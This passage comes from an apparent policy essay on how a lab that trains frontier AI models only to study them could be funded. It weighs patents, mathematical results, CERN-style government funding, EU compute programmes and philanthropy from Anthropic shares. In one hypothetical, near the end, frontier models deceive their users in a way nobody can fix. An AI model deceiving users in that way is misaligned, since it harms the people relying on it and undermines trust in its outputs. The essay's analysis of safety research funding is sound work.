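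A study-only lab may struggle to satisfy the patent rules on both inventorship and subject matter. Researchers who learn an idea by studying a model and work out how to use it have a good claim to be inventors, but the idea is often a fact about nature, which can't be patented on its own. If they instead run the model to design molecules, the results are patentable, but the researchers have a weaker claim to have invented them. The lab would do best if its researchers used what they learned from the model to design something new themselves.

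Even a strong patent normally expires 20 years after the application date, so a drug that spends ten of those years in development has about ten years of protection left when it goes on sale.

### 722 manuscripts without a price

The biggest collection of discoveries from a frontier model so far is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in computer science, and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis.

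Most of the results took little compute once the model existed. OpenAI says the average one used as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. If each failed attempt used as much compute as a successful one, a family of results took the equivalent of roughly 30 hours, including the failures.

OpenAI made these discoveries by running the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* a single agent had written nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. A study-only lab could also make discoveries by running its model, since it would pick the problems and nobody outside would use the model, but this would not be microscope AI either.

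Some of the work is wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. This makes Arrow's problem worse, because a buyer who has read one of these papers may still have to pay an expert to find out whether it is worth anything.

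Even if every result were correct, OpenAI could not have charged much for them. It cannot patent a theorem, and mathematicians do not normally pay for each other's proofs. It published the manuscripts under an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The benefits go to whoever builds on the results. This had already happened with a result from May, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits with inspiring further work.

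The only obvious price for a discovery in mathematics is a prize. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down and carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians working on related questions, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and spent about $15 million of compute on the problem. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the compute figure is right, the prize would have covered a fifteenth of the cost, and OpenAI did not intend to claim it.

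Some mathematics has commercial uses, and Engadget mentions improvements to important computer algorithms among the results. A lab could keep a faster algorithm secret and use it, or license software that contains it. But Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI urged AI companies to publish results promptly and not to turn them into marketing exercises. A study-only lab that hid theorems to sell them would annoy the researchers whose good opinion it needed.

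Secrecy might not last long either. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It also had a much stronger new model to test. Four days later, about 10,000 agents working at once had produced a proof. The rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had actually solved a related problem. Since a garbled rumour helped set off a rival's effort, a lab with a secret discovery would have to hide even the fact that it had one.

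The dispute also matters for contract research. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central question as whether researchers can safely use AI labs' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the two mathematicians' work before it was public. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Drug companies that hand over their own data, as MSD is doing, will want stronger assurances. A study-only lab could offer better ones because it collects no data from users, but it would have to promise not to train its next model on what its clients provide.

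OpenAI benefits from its mathematical results without charging for them. Lee suggests that the results support the idea that its models are approaching general intelligence, which could help the company reach a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion when it goes public. Unlike OpenAI, a study-only lab with the same theorems could not offer investors part of a company that sells its models.

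## The case for a publicly funded research facility

Arrow thought that private business would spend too little on research whose results are hard to sell, and concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, should pay for it. Governments have funded European particle physics this way for more than seventy years. They paid billions of Swiss francs for the machine that found the Higgs boson, though nobody expected the particle to earn money.

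Knowledge of what happens inside frontier models is hard to sell, and it would help every country that has to regulate such models or live with them, including countries that paid nothing towards it. Governments can spread the cost over many taxpayers and years. They don't need sales or a rising share price, so they have less reason than investors to push a lab towards deployment. They have also paid for single machines that cost far more than the $2.4 billion plan to train one model and study it for three years.

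### How CERN gets its money

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states, which pay in proportion to their national income. They owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs (CHF) in 2026, according to CERN's table of contributions. Germany pays 20.4% of this, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Germany's contribution is CHF 252 million, or about three francs per inhabitant, while Estonia's is CHF 2 million.

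CERN's member states joined by treaty, so their parliaments don't vote each year on whether to keep funding a particular machine. CERN plans several years ahead and can pay for large projects mostly out of its regular income. It expects to pay for its proposed next collider, estimated at CHF 15 billion, the same way, although it also hopes for money from the United States and perhaps from private donors.

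Sharing the cost among several countries makes a facility's income fairly safe. When Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, could not pay its full contribution after the Russian invasion in 2022, CERN's council waived CHF 500,000 and raised the members' payments slightly to cover it.

Governments also get some of their money back through contracts. According to *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, CERN divides each member's share of its supply contracts by that member's share of the budget, and calls a country "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1. CERN credits each contract to the country where the goods are made. An AI facility in Europe would do badly on this measure, because much of its budget would go to chips made outside Europe.

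### What the Large Hadron Collider cost

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at close to the speed of light. According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, CERN's share of the materials cost CHF 4.33 billion. During the machine's second run, CERN reported that its share was CHF 6.51 billion including its own staff. The detectors that record the collisions cost about CHF 1.5 billion, paid partly by CERN and partly by separate collaborations of research institutes.

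Non-member countries also helped CERN build the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN credits Japan, the United States, India and others with speeding up the project. Much of their help was equipment, such as magnets that American and Japanese laboratories built to squeeze the beams just before they collide. CERN also saved money by reusing the tunnel of an earlier collider.

Running the LHC takes about 80% of CERN's annual budget. Operation cost about CHF 1.1 billion a year between 2009 and 2012, so four years of it cost as much as all the materials.

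Physicists began thinking about the Large Hadron Collider in the early 1980s. The CERN Council approved it in 1994, and it started up in 2008. CERN plans to restart it in mid-2030 after an upgrade and run it for at least another decade. The machine would then have served researchers for more than 30 years.

### The Super Collider and ITER

At about the same time, the United States tried to build a larger collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, with a ring 87 kilometres long under Texas. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993, and most of the foreign contributions that Washington had counted on never came. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been dug.

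Congress had to approve money for the Super Collider every year, and could stop the project at each vote. The Large Hadron Collider belonged to CERN, which already had a treaty, an income and a tunnel for the machine. A study-only lab that depended on annual votes would face the same risk of cancellation as the Super Collider.

A government would lose less by cancelling an AI lab than the United States lost by cancelling the Superconducting Super Collider. Nobody wanted the collider's 20 kilometres of empty tunnel, but a government could resell a data centre or lease its chips to companies. That resale value also makes cancellation more tempting.

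ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, has survived despite huge overruns. The EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and operation with the full fuel mixture to 2039, and added €5 billion to a cost that was already around €20 billion.

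The partners contribute mostly parts rather than cash. Each partner wanted its own industry to learn how to make the difficult components, so factories on different continents made sections of the same steel vessel. Some sections did not fit together well enough to weld and needed long repairs. Contributions in kind bring in countries that would not send cash, but they work best when engineers can settle the design many years in advance. An AI lab would struggle to design a training run around chips that seven governments had each promised to deliver a decade later.

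### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It describes an institution, governed by a board of national representatives, that would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institution would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe for some programmes and use in-house teams in secure buildings for others, such as training large models.

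CFG puts the institution's cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money, and the institution would also earn some by licensing technology and renting out spare compute. In a separate article, CFG estimated that the institution would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to compete with private labs by 2026. CFG also gives a figure of €400 million for about 5,000 of these chips, including the cost of connecting them. At that price, 200,000 would cost €16 billion, or about half the budget.

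At least a quarter of the institution's compute and staff spending would go to foundational work, including interpretability. CFG wants to protect this share because it expects money to shift towards work that produces faster results. A quarter of €30 billion is €7.5 billion, enough to pay for the $2.4 billion plan at least three times.

The institution would deploy its models, however, and CFG's release rules are the opposite of what a study-only lab would want. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. If later models were too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, it would set up a product team and sell access itself. CFG thinks this revenue could exceed what the research programmes need. The institution would therefore operate more like Anthropic as its models became more capable.

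In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposes a civilian project that would eventually become the world's leading AI developer. A coalition of companies and countries would start small, first developing chips and data centres that are extremely hard to steal from. It would then work on safety and agree on a plan for scaling up, and only then train models far beyond human level. Finally, it would distribute distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large one.

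Brundage's project would hold back its best models for longer than CFG's would, and its early stages would resemble a study-only lab. He also gives governments a noncommercial reason to fund it, because a project far ahead of all the others could take its time on safety. He is not sure the plan is right, and he thinks the idea lacks support mainly because nobody has worked out the details.

The EU's scientific advisers recommended something much narrower, to help scientists use AI in their research. Science|Business reported that the proposal fell well short of what campaigners for a CERN for AI wanted.

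All three proposals end with people using the models, so none is a plan for a publicly funded lab that only studies its models. The easiest way to create one would probably be to fund CFG's foundational programmes separately, with a budget for training their own models.

### What governments have paid for

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024. The Commission is delivering it through RAISE, a virtual institute that links existing centres instead of building a new one. Its core is €107 million in grant calls, according to Science|Business. RAISE covers both the use of AI in science and the science of AI itself, and was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The pilot for the science of AI, the part closest to what a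 study-only lab would do, has a budget of €17 million (DevelopmentAid, *Apply AI*), less than a thousandth of what CFG asked for.

The EU has been much more ambitious about hardware. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Private consortia would build and run the sites. Eighteen countries and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, would provide the public contribution by jointly buying computing time.

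The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the plan would combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment. The EU would provide half of the public money, paid to each site in two phases. The first phase totals only €1 billion across all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

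The EU is also paying to train a large model. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build EUROPA, an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the Commission wants businesses, researchers and public institutions to use it. Scientists will be able to examine it, but it counts as deployed because anyone can run it.

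It may not be a frontier model either, since Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. If EuroHPC's machines were equivalent to 100,000 advanced chips, which is probably generous, that would be up to 2,500 chips for a year. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, this is worth about $66 million, about an eighth of the cost of a $500 million final run.

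OpenEuroLLM, another European project, trains much smaller models, with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, on public supercomputers. It promises in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* to publish the training data and code as well as the models. The most detailed interpretability methods already take thousands of GPU-hours on models about the size of the 9-billion-parameter one. Researchers who want to know why a model learned something would probably learn more from that model than from a far larger one whose data are secret.

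In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives academic researchers free access to compute, data and models, many of them donated by companies. The task force that designed the full version had requested $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot started with far less. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to train models for science and build AI agents that speed up research. The Genesis Mission's models are meant to produce results in fields such as fusion and materials, so a project to study frontier models themselves would look quite different.

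The United Kingdom paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully to researchers in 2025, and has promised to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Its AI Security Institute studies frontier models that companies train.

Governments may soon have access to enough hardware for a frontier training run, whatever they plan to use it for. The table below assumes a lab could use all of each machine for 90 days, at $3 per chip per hour. The values are rough because the chips differ.

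| Machine | Advanced AI chips | Value of 90 days' use |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | $35 million |
| The EU's largest existing "AI factory" | 25,000 | $162 million |
| Medium gigafactory, second phase | 75,000 | $486 million |
| Large gigafactory | 100,000 | $648 million |

Agence Europe is the source for the second row. The EU's gigafactories would be the first to reach the $500 million assumed for a final run, but nobody has started building them. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it is building with Nvidia and Oracle.

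No government has announced plans to train a frontier model only to study it. The EU's stated aims for its programmes are mostly competitiveness and independence from foreign suppliers, and a model reserved for study would do little for either.

### Thirty years or five

Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over its useful life. A $5 billion research facility that lasts 30 years, as a collider can, depreciates by about $167 million a year. If the same money buys AI chips that last five years, the depreciation is $1 billion a year. A government would have to buy the chips six times, for $30 billion, to keep the facility up to date for 30 years.

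Some of the money would pay for things that last longer than chips. If $2 billion went to buildings and power supply with a 30-year life, and $3 billion to chips, depreciation would be about $667 million a year, still four times as much as for the collider.

However, a collider costs a lot to run. Over 30 years, the LHC's CHF 6.51 billion comes to CHF 217 million a year, which is much less than the CHF 1.1 billion a year that CERN spent on operating it. An AI facility has the opposite pattern. Suppose that the $5 billion buys 100,000 chips, and that each uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $130 million a year. By coincidence, the facility would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours, the same as CERN. With 300 staff at $1 million each, a salary budget that public-sector pay rules might not allow, the yearly total is about $1.4 billion:

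| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Depreciation over five years | $1 billion |
| Staff | $300 million |
| Electricity | $130 million |

This is similar to what CERN's members already pay each year. On these numbers, a group of rich countries could afford a study-only facility even with short-lived equipment.

A publicly funded facility would struggle to keep up with the growing cost of staying at the frontier. If research compute costs start at $1.5 billion and triple every year, as assumed earlier, a facility that provides $1 billion of compute a year would cover two-thirds of the cost in the first year, 22% in the second, 7% in the third, and less than 3% in the fourth. CERN's members have never had to triple their payments every year, and they seem unlikely to agree to it.

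On the same assumptions, CFG's three-year budget of €30 billion would last longer. It would pay for three years of research compute at the frontier, with money left over, but not for a fourth. As CFG points out, that budget equals a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

A supporter could reply that the long-lived instrument is the model, because chips wear out but a trained model is a list of numbers that researchers can keep for as long as they like. If a government trained one frontier model for $1.5 billion, including the experiments, and researchers studied it for ten years, the model would cost $150 million a year before staff and the compute for studying it. Between training runs, many teams could share the chips, much as nine experiments share the LHC's beams. I think this is the best version of the analogy. It suits research on how large models represent what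 they know, which may not change much from one generation to the next, but it suits research on the dangers of the newest systems much less well.

### How fast governments can buy

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. The Commission once expected to choose the winners by the end of that year, but did not open the call for bids until July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that in early November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites to February 2027 because some countries had not finished approving their contributions. EuroHPC's notice set the large sites' deadline at 3 December, while El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December.

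European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delay to the AI gigafactories very regrettable. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she said that projects worth billions need several countries and companies to work together, and that the governments had asked for more time. When the Commission first asked who was interested, it expected four or five applicants but heard about 77 projects across 60 locations.

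The Commission hopes to choose the winners in early 2027. Sites must open within 18 months of signing a contract, so the first might open in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement. Frontier costs would grow about 47-fold in that time if they tripled every year, and about 11-fold if they doubled. The LHC took 14 years to build after its approval, but this did little harm because the Higgs boson could still be found.

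Governments can move faster when one country pays for one modest machine. The United Kingdom announced Isambard-AI in 2023 and had it fully running in less than two years. The EU also orders modest machines, such as LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland with American chips. EuroHPC and six countries will pay for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). But these machines are too small for a frontier run, and adding more countries to pay for a bigger one adds the budget procedures that slowed the gigafactories down.

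A government could get computing capacity sooner by renting it from a cloud company for a few months, as Anthropic does. CFG wants its proposed institution to be exempt from ordinary public hiring and purchasing rules, and cites the British institute as proof that a government can create an organization that works like a start-up.

### Secrecy and military interest

CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI lab's models would be easier to steal than CERN's 27-kilometre collider, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a few portable drives.

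A publicly funded lab would have to publish its findings but guard its models, and guarding them would make its science harder to check. At CERN, institutes from all over the world run the detectors and analyse the data. An AI facility could let outside researchers work on its models inside a secure building. This would probably be less convenient than CERN's arrangement, but more open than what private labs offer.

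Brundage thinks that good security would need close government involvement. The National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, might regularly attack the project to test its defences. The agencies best able to protect a withheld model would also be among those most interested in using it, and Brundage warns that their involvement could give them real control of the project, or make it look as if they had it.

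Military interest helps with funding, though, and even CERN may have benefited from it. In a sceptical history of its founding, Seifert argues that European physicists lacked the political skill to get a shared accelerator built and needed France, which wanted to become a nuclear power, to move the project forward. Many historians link the Super Collider's cancellation partly to the end of the Cold War, when American politicians no longer felt they had to beat the Soviet Union at physics.

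AI matters far more to armies and intelligence services than the search for the Higgs boson did. A government that funds a frontier lab generously might then want to use its models to break into an enemy's networks. This would be deployment, even if no customer used the models. The United States has put the Genesis Mission under the Department of Energy, which is also responsible for its nuclear weapons.

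A group of countries might resist this better than one country could, since each member would object if the others used the model against it. But the members would also have to trust each other with the weights, and CFG would let only trusted allies become full members.

### Doing what companies already do

No company would have built the Large Hadron Collider, but companies train frontier models every few months, so a finance minister could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for another one that nobody would be allowed to use.

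One argument for public funding is that companies choose what to study and what to publish. A public lab could let independent scientists examine a frontier model at every stage of its training, including versions that a company would never show anyone. It could also train two models that differ in only one respect to find out what causes a dangerous behaviour, which is hard to justify commercially at $500 million a model. Its scientists would have no product to sell, so they could give governments advice that companies have an interest in softening.

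None of this research requires the newest model, and some of it requires only a law giving public researchers access to the companies' models. Such a law would cost far less than $5 billion, though governments can't order a company to run an expensive experiment as easily as they can pay for one.

The EU's gigafactories might make a public research lab cheaper to set up. The bidding rules require a site to divide its compute equally between training models and running them, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews with people involved in the bids. They said that demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for running models, and that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own. If they are right, the gigafactories will have training capacity that companies don't want and a public research lab could use.

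The EU and its members plan to buy up to €10 billion of computing time at these sites. The $1.5 billion of research compute behind one frontier model would take roughly an eighth of that. A study-only lab would have to compete for its share with start-ups, universities and public agencies from 18 countries. Most of these competitors could promise their governments something people will use.

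## The case for philanthropic funding

A donor may fund research that produces nothing to use or sell, whereas governments usually want something that people will use and investors want something they can sell. The W. M. Keck Foundation gave about $140 million, most of the cost, for a pair of telescopes in Hawaii that nobody expected to earn money. A donor who wanted to know what happens inside frontier models could pay for a training run without expecting a financial return, and would lose nothing if the lab never released the model.

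Philanthropy could now fund a frontier lab, because Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to give away a large part of their shares, which are now worth far more than a training run costs. Earlier donations were much smaller. OpenAI's early donors gave it $137 million in cash, and AI safety donors still give on roughly that scale.

### What donors give to AI safety

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, back Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. It has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That averages about $650 million a year, but the total includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

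In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. That is more than OpenAI received in cash from all its donors. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

Most safety groups raise much less. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced its latest funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought in its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz then gave $10 million. Sampura Research, a new nonprofit that wants to combine human and AI judgement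 to oversee models, has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, started with nearly $30 million.

| Recipient | Donations and pledges | Share of a $500 million final run |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | 32% |
| LawZero, at its launch | $30 million | 6% |
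| FAR.AI | $30 million | 6% |
| MIRI | $13.4 million | 3% |
| Sampura Research | $10.7 million | 2% |
| Total | $244 million | 49% |

Together, these donations would pay for about half of one final training run, or a sixth of the $1.5 billion of research compute leading up to it. Anthropic used that much research compute about every week in the first half of 2026.

Some of these grants cover several years, and the table leaves out many small ones. A reasonable guess is that donors spend $200 million to $400 million a year on AI safety. At the midpoint of that range, Anthropic spends about $40 on research compute for every dollar that donors give to the whole field.

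The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more to give. It planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to TBPN Digest's brief summary *OpenAI's new nonprofit foundation to spend $1B in 2026* (2026), which doesn't break the figure down. Only part of the money is for AI safety. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its grants in health and life sciences, and put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of "AI resilience", which covers the new problems that more capable AI creates. A study-only lab could apply to Zaremba, but the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and the lab would be rejecting OpenAI's business model.

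### What donated money has built

The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has probably achieved the most in model training with donated money. It publishes the weights of its Olmo language models along with the training data, the code and intermediate versions from the training run. Researchers can therefore look up what data a model was trained on before it learned something, which commercial developers almost never allow.

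The Allen Institute for AI's largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many. The institute doesn't rely only on donations. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to its work on open models for science. If a lab founded by a billionaire needed public money and a chip maker's help to train models of this size, a frontier lab would need much richer donors.

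LawZero's purpose is closer to that of a study-only lab. Bengio founded it in Montreal in June 2025 as a nonprofit, to protect its research from commercial and government pressure. It had 15 researchers and backers who included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, and Schmidt Sciences, the research organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt (The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*). LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system that observes and explains but does not act. Like microscope AI, it is meant to provide knowledge without the dangers of an agent. But a successful Scientist AI would be deployed, since people would ask it questions and rely on its answers, and Bengio also wants it to check the actions of other companies' agents. LawZero's launch money would have covered about three weeks of a year-long $500 million training run, or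 five days of a three-month one.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) avoids almost all of the cost of training. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to join them. They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for encryption. For a long time, people invented encryption methods, broke them and patched them, until researchers defined security precisely and built methods they could prove met the definition. RESI argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that a whole class of problems is absent.

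RESI, an institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, takes public donations through its host charity, the Edward Charles Foundation, according to its donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*. Its research needs mathematicians more than chips. It plans to use frontier AI agents at every stage, from suggesting ideas to checking proofs, so it benefits from other companies' decisions to deploy their models. A study-only lab with the same donors would have to spend billions of dollars building the kind of models RESI can rent.

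### The new money from Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. The company has set up a Public Benefit Fund with about 5% of its shares. It also matches employees' share donations, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff.

The sizes of these promises are easiest to compare at the IPO price of $83 a share:

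| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.36 billion | $113 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Company's match of employees' gifts | 550 million | $46 billion | Employees |
| Employees' own gifts | 240 million | $20 billion | Employees |
| Total | 3 billion | $249 billion | |

The founders' figure is 80% of the shareholdings reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and is close to KSL's $112 billion. The size of the fund comes from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. The last two rows are based on TechCrunch's estimates, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, and the employees' gifts are the roughest number in the table. If none of these promises overlap,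 they total just under 18% of the company. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, reported in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that it has dedicated roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

The $2.4 billion plan for a single model would take about 1% of this money. Four years of frontier research compute, at $60 billion, would take about a quarter. A single donor could pay for the $2.4 billion plan. Chris Olah, whose ideas about microscope AI started this discussion, is one of the seven founders, and his pledge is worth about $16 billion at the IPO price. The plan would take 15% of that. He hasn't said that he wants to fund such a lab, and he may well prefer the interpretability research he can do at Anthropic.

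The best argument for philanthropic funding is that dozens of people who understand the idea, many of whom worry about AI safety, will now have enough money between them to pay for a large training run. In 2019, a study-only lab would have needed one of the richest people in the world to pay for one. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees' donations are likely to go to AI safety and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where each dollar does the most good.

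Even this much money would not keep a lab at the frontier for long. If costs tripled every year, the full $249 billion would cover five years of research compute ($181.5 billion in total), but the sixth year alone would cost $364.5 billion. An endowment would not keep up either. At a 5% return, $16 billion would provide $800 million a year, enough to repeat the $2.4 billion plan every three years at today's prices, but after three years of tripling costs a frontier model would cost 27 times as much.

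### Promises, prices and lock-ups

No one can force the founders to give. Anthropic's prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and Faisal notes that the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

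The value of the pledges also changes quickly. In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth over $110 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.4 billion.

The donors also cannot sell all their shares at once, because Anthropic has a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a set period. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes the schedule from before Anthropic enlarged the offering. Under it, employees, directors other than the founders, and some other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and about 1.6 billion by early February 2027. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results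 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner, so by about mid-May.

Anthropic employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, price and date of a sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days (Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*). A study-only lab that relied on employees' donations would probably not have much cash before the second half of 2027.

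Selling would take longer still, because the 3 billion promised shares are about three times what Anthropic sold in its IPO, and selling them quickly would push down the price of those left. Many employees will also use donor-advised funds, where a donor gives shares now, gets the tax benefit, and recommends charities later. The money can stay in these funds for years.

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. A four-year programme at the frontier would need an average of $15 billion a year for research compute, or 40% of that. A single cause is unlikely to get that much, but $2.4 billion spread over three years would take only about 2% of the annual total.

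### A lab that lives on Anthropic's success

This money exists because Anthropic sells access to Claude. A study-only lab that accepted it would not deploy models itself, but its funding would depend on another lab deploying them successfully.

A lab funded with Anthropic shares could lose money by doing its job well. Suppose a donor gives it $10 billion in shares, and it then discovers that frontier models deceive their users in a way that nobody can fix. Publishing the finding could sharply reduce Anthropic's share price and, with it, the lab's budget. The lab would also lose money if governments ordered the pause in AI development that some safety donors want.

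If donors give the lab Anthropic shares, the simplest way to keep its budget from depending on Anthropic's success is to sell the shares as soon as possible and hold cash and government bonds. Grants from the Rockefeller Foundation no longer depend on the price of oil in the same way. The lab would still depend on donors who hold Anthropic shares for its next round of funding, unless it trained one model and stopped.

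A lab that kept its Anthropic shares would have some protection against a fall in their price, because that price and the cost of frontier training should often move together. If demand for AI collapsed, the shares would lose value, but chips would also become cheaper to rent and other developers would train smaller models. The lab would not be protected if Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, because the lab's budget would shrink while frontier models kept advancing.

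Existing safety donors have a similar problem. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. Their grants to safety research may still come to depend on how well Anthropic does.

This shows that one lab might do without deployment if other developers earn enough to support it, but not that AI developers as a group could. That may be good enough for a donor who wants a frontier model that outsiders can study free of commercial pressure, though it will seriously disappoint anyone who hoped a study-only lab would prove the commercial race unnecessary.

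### Why donors might refuse

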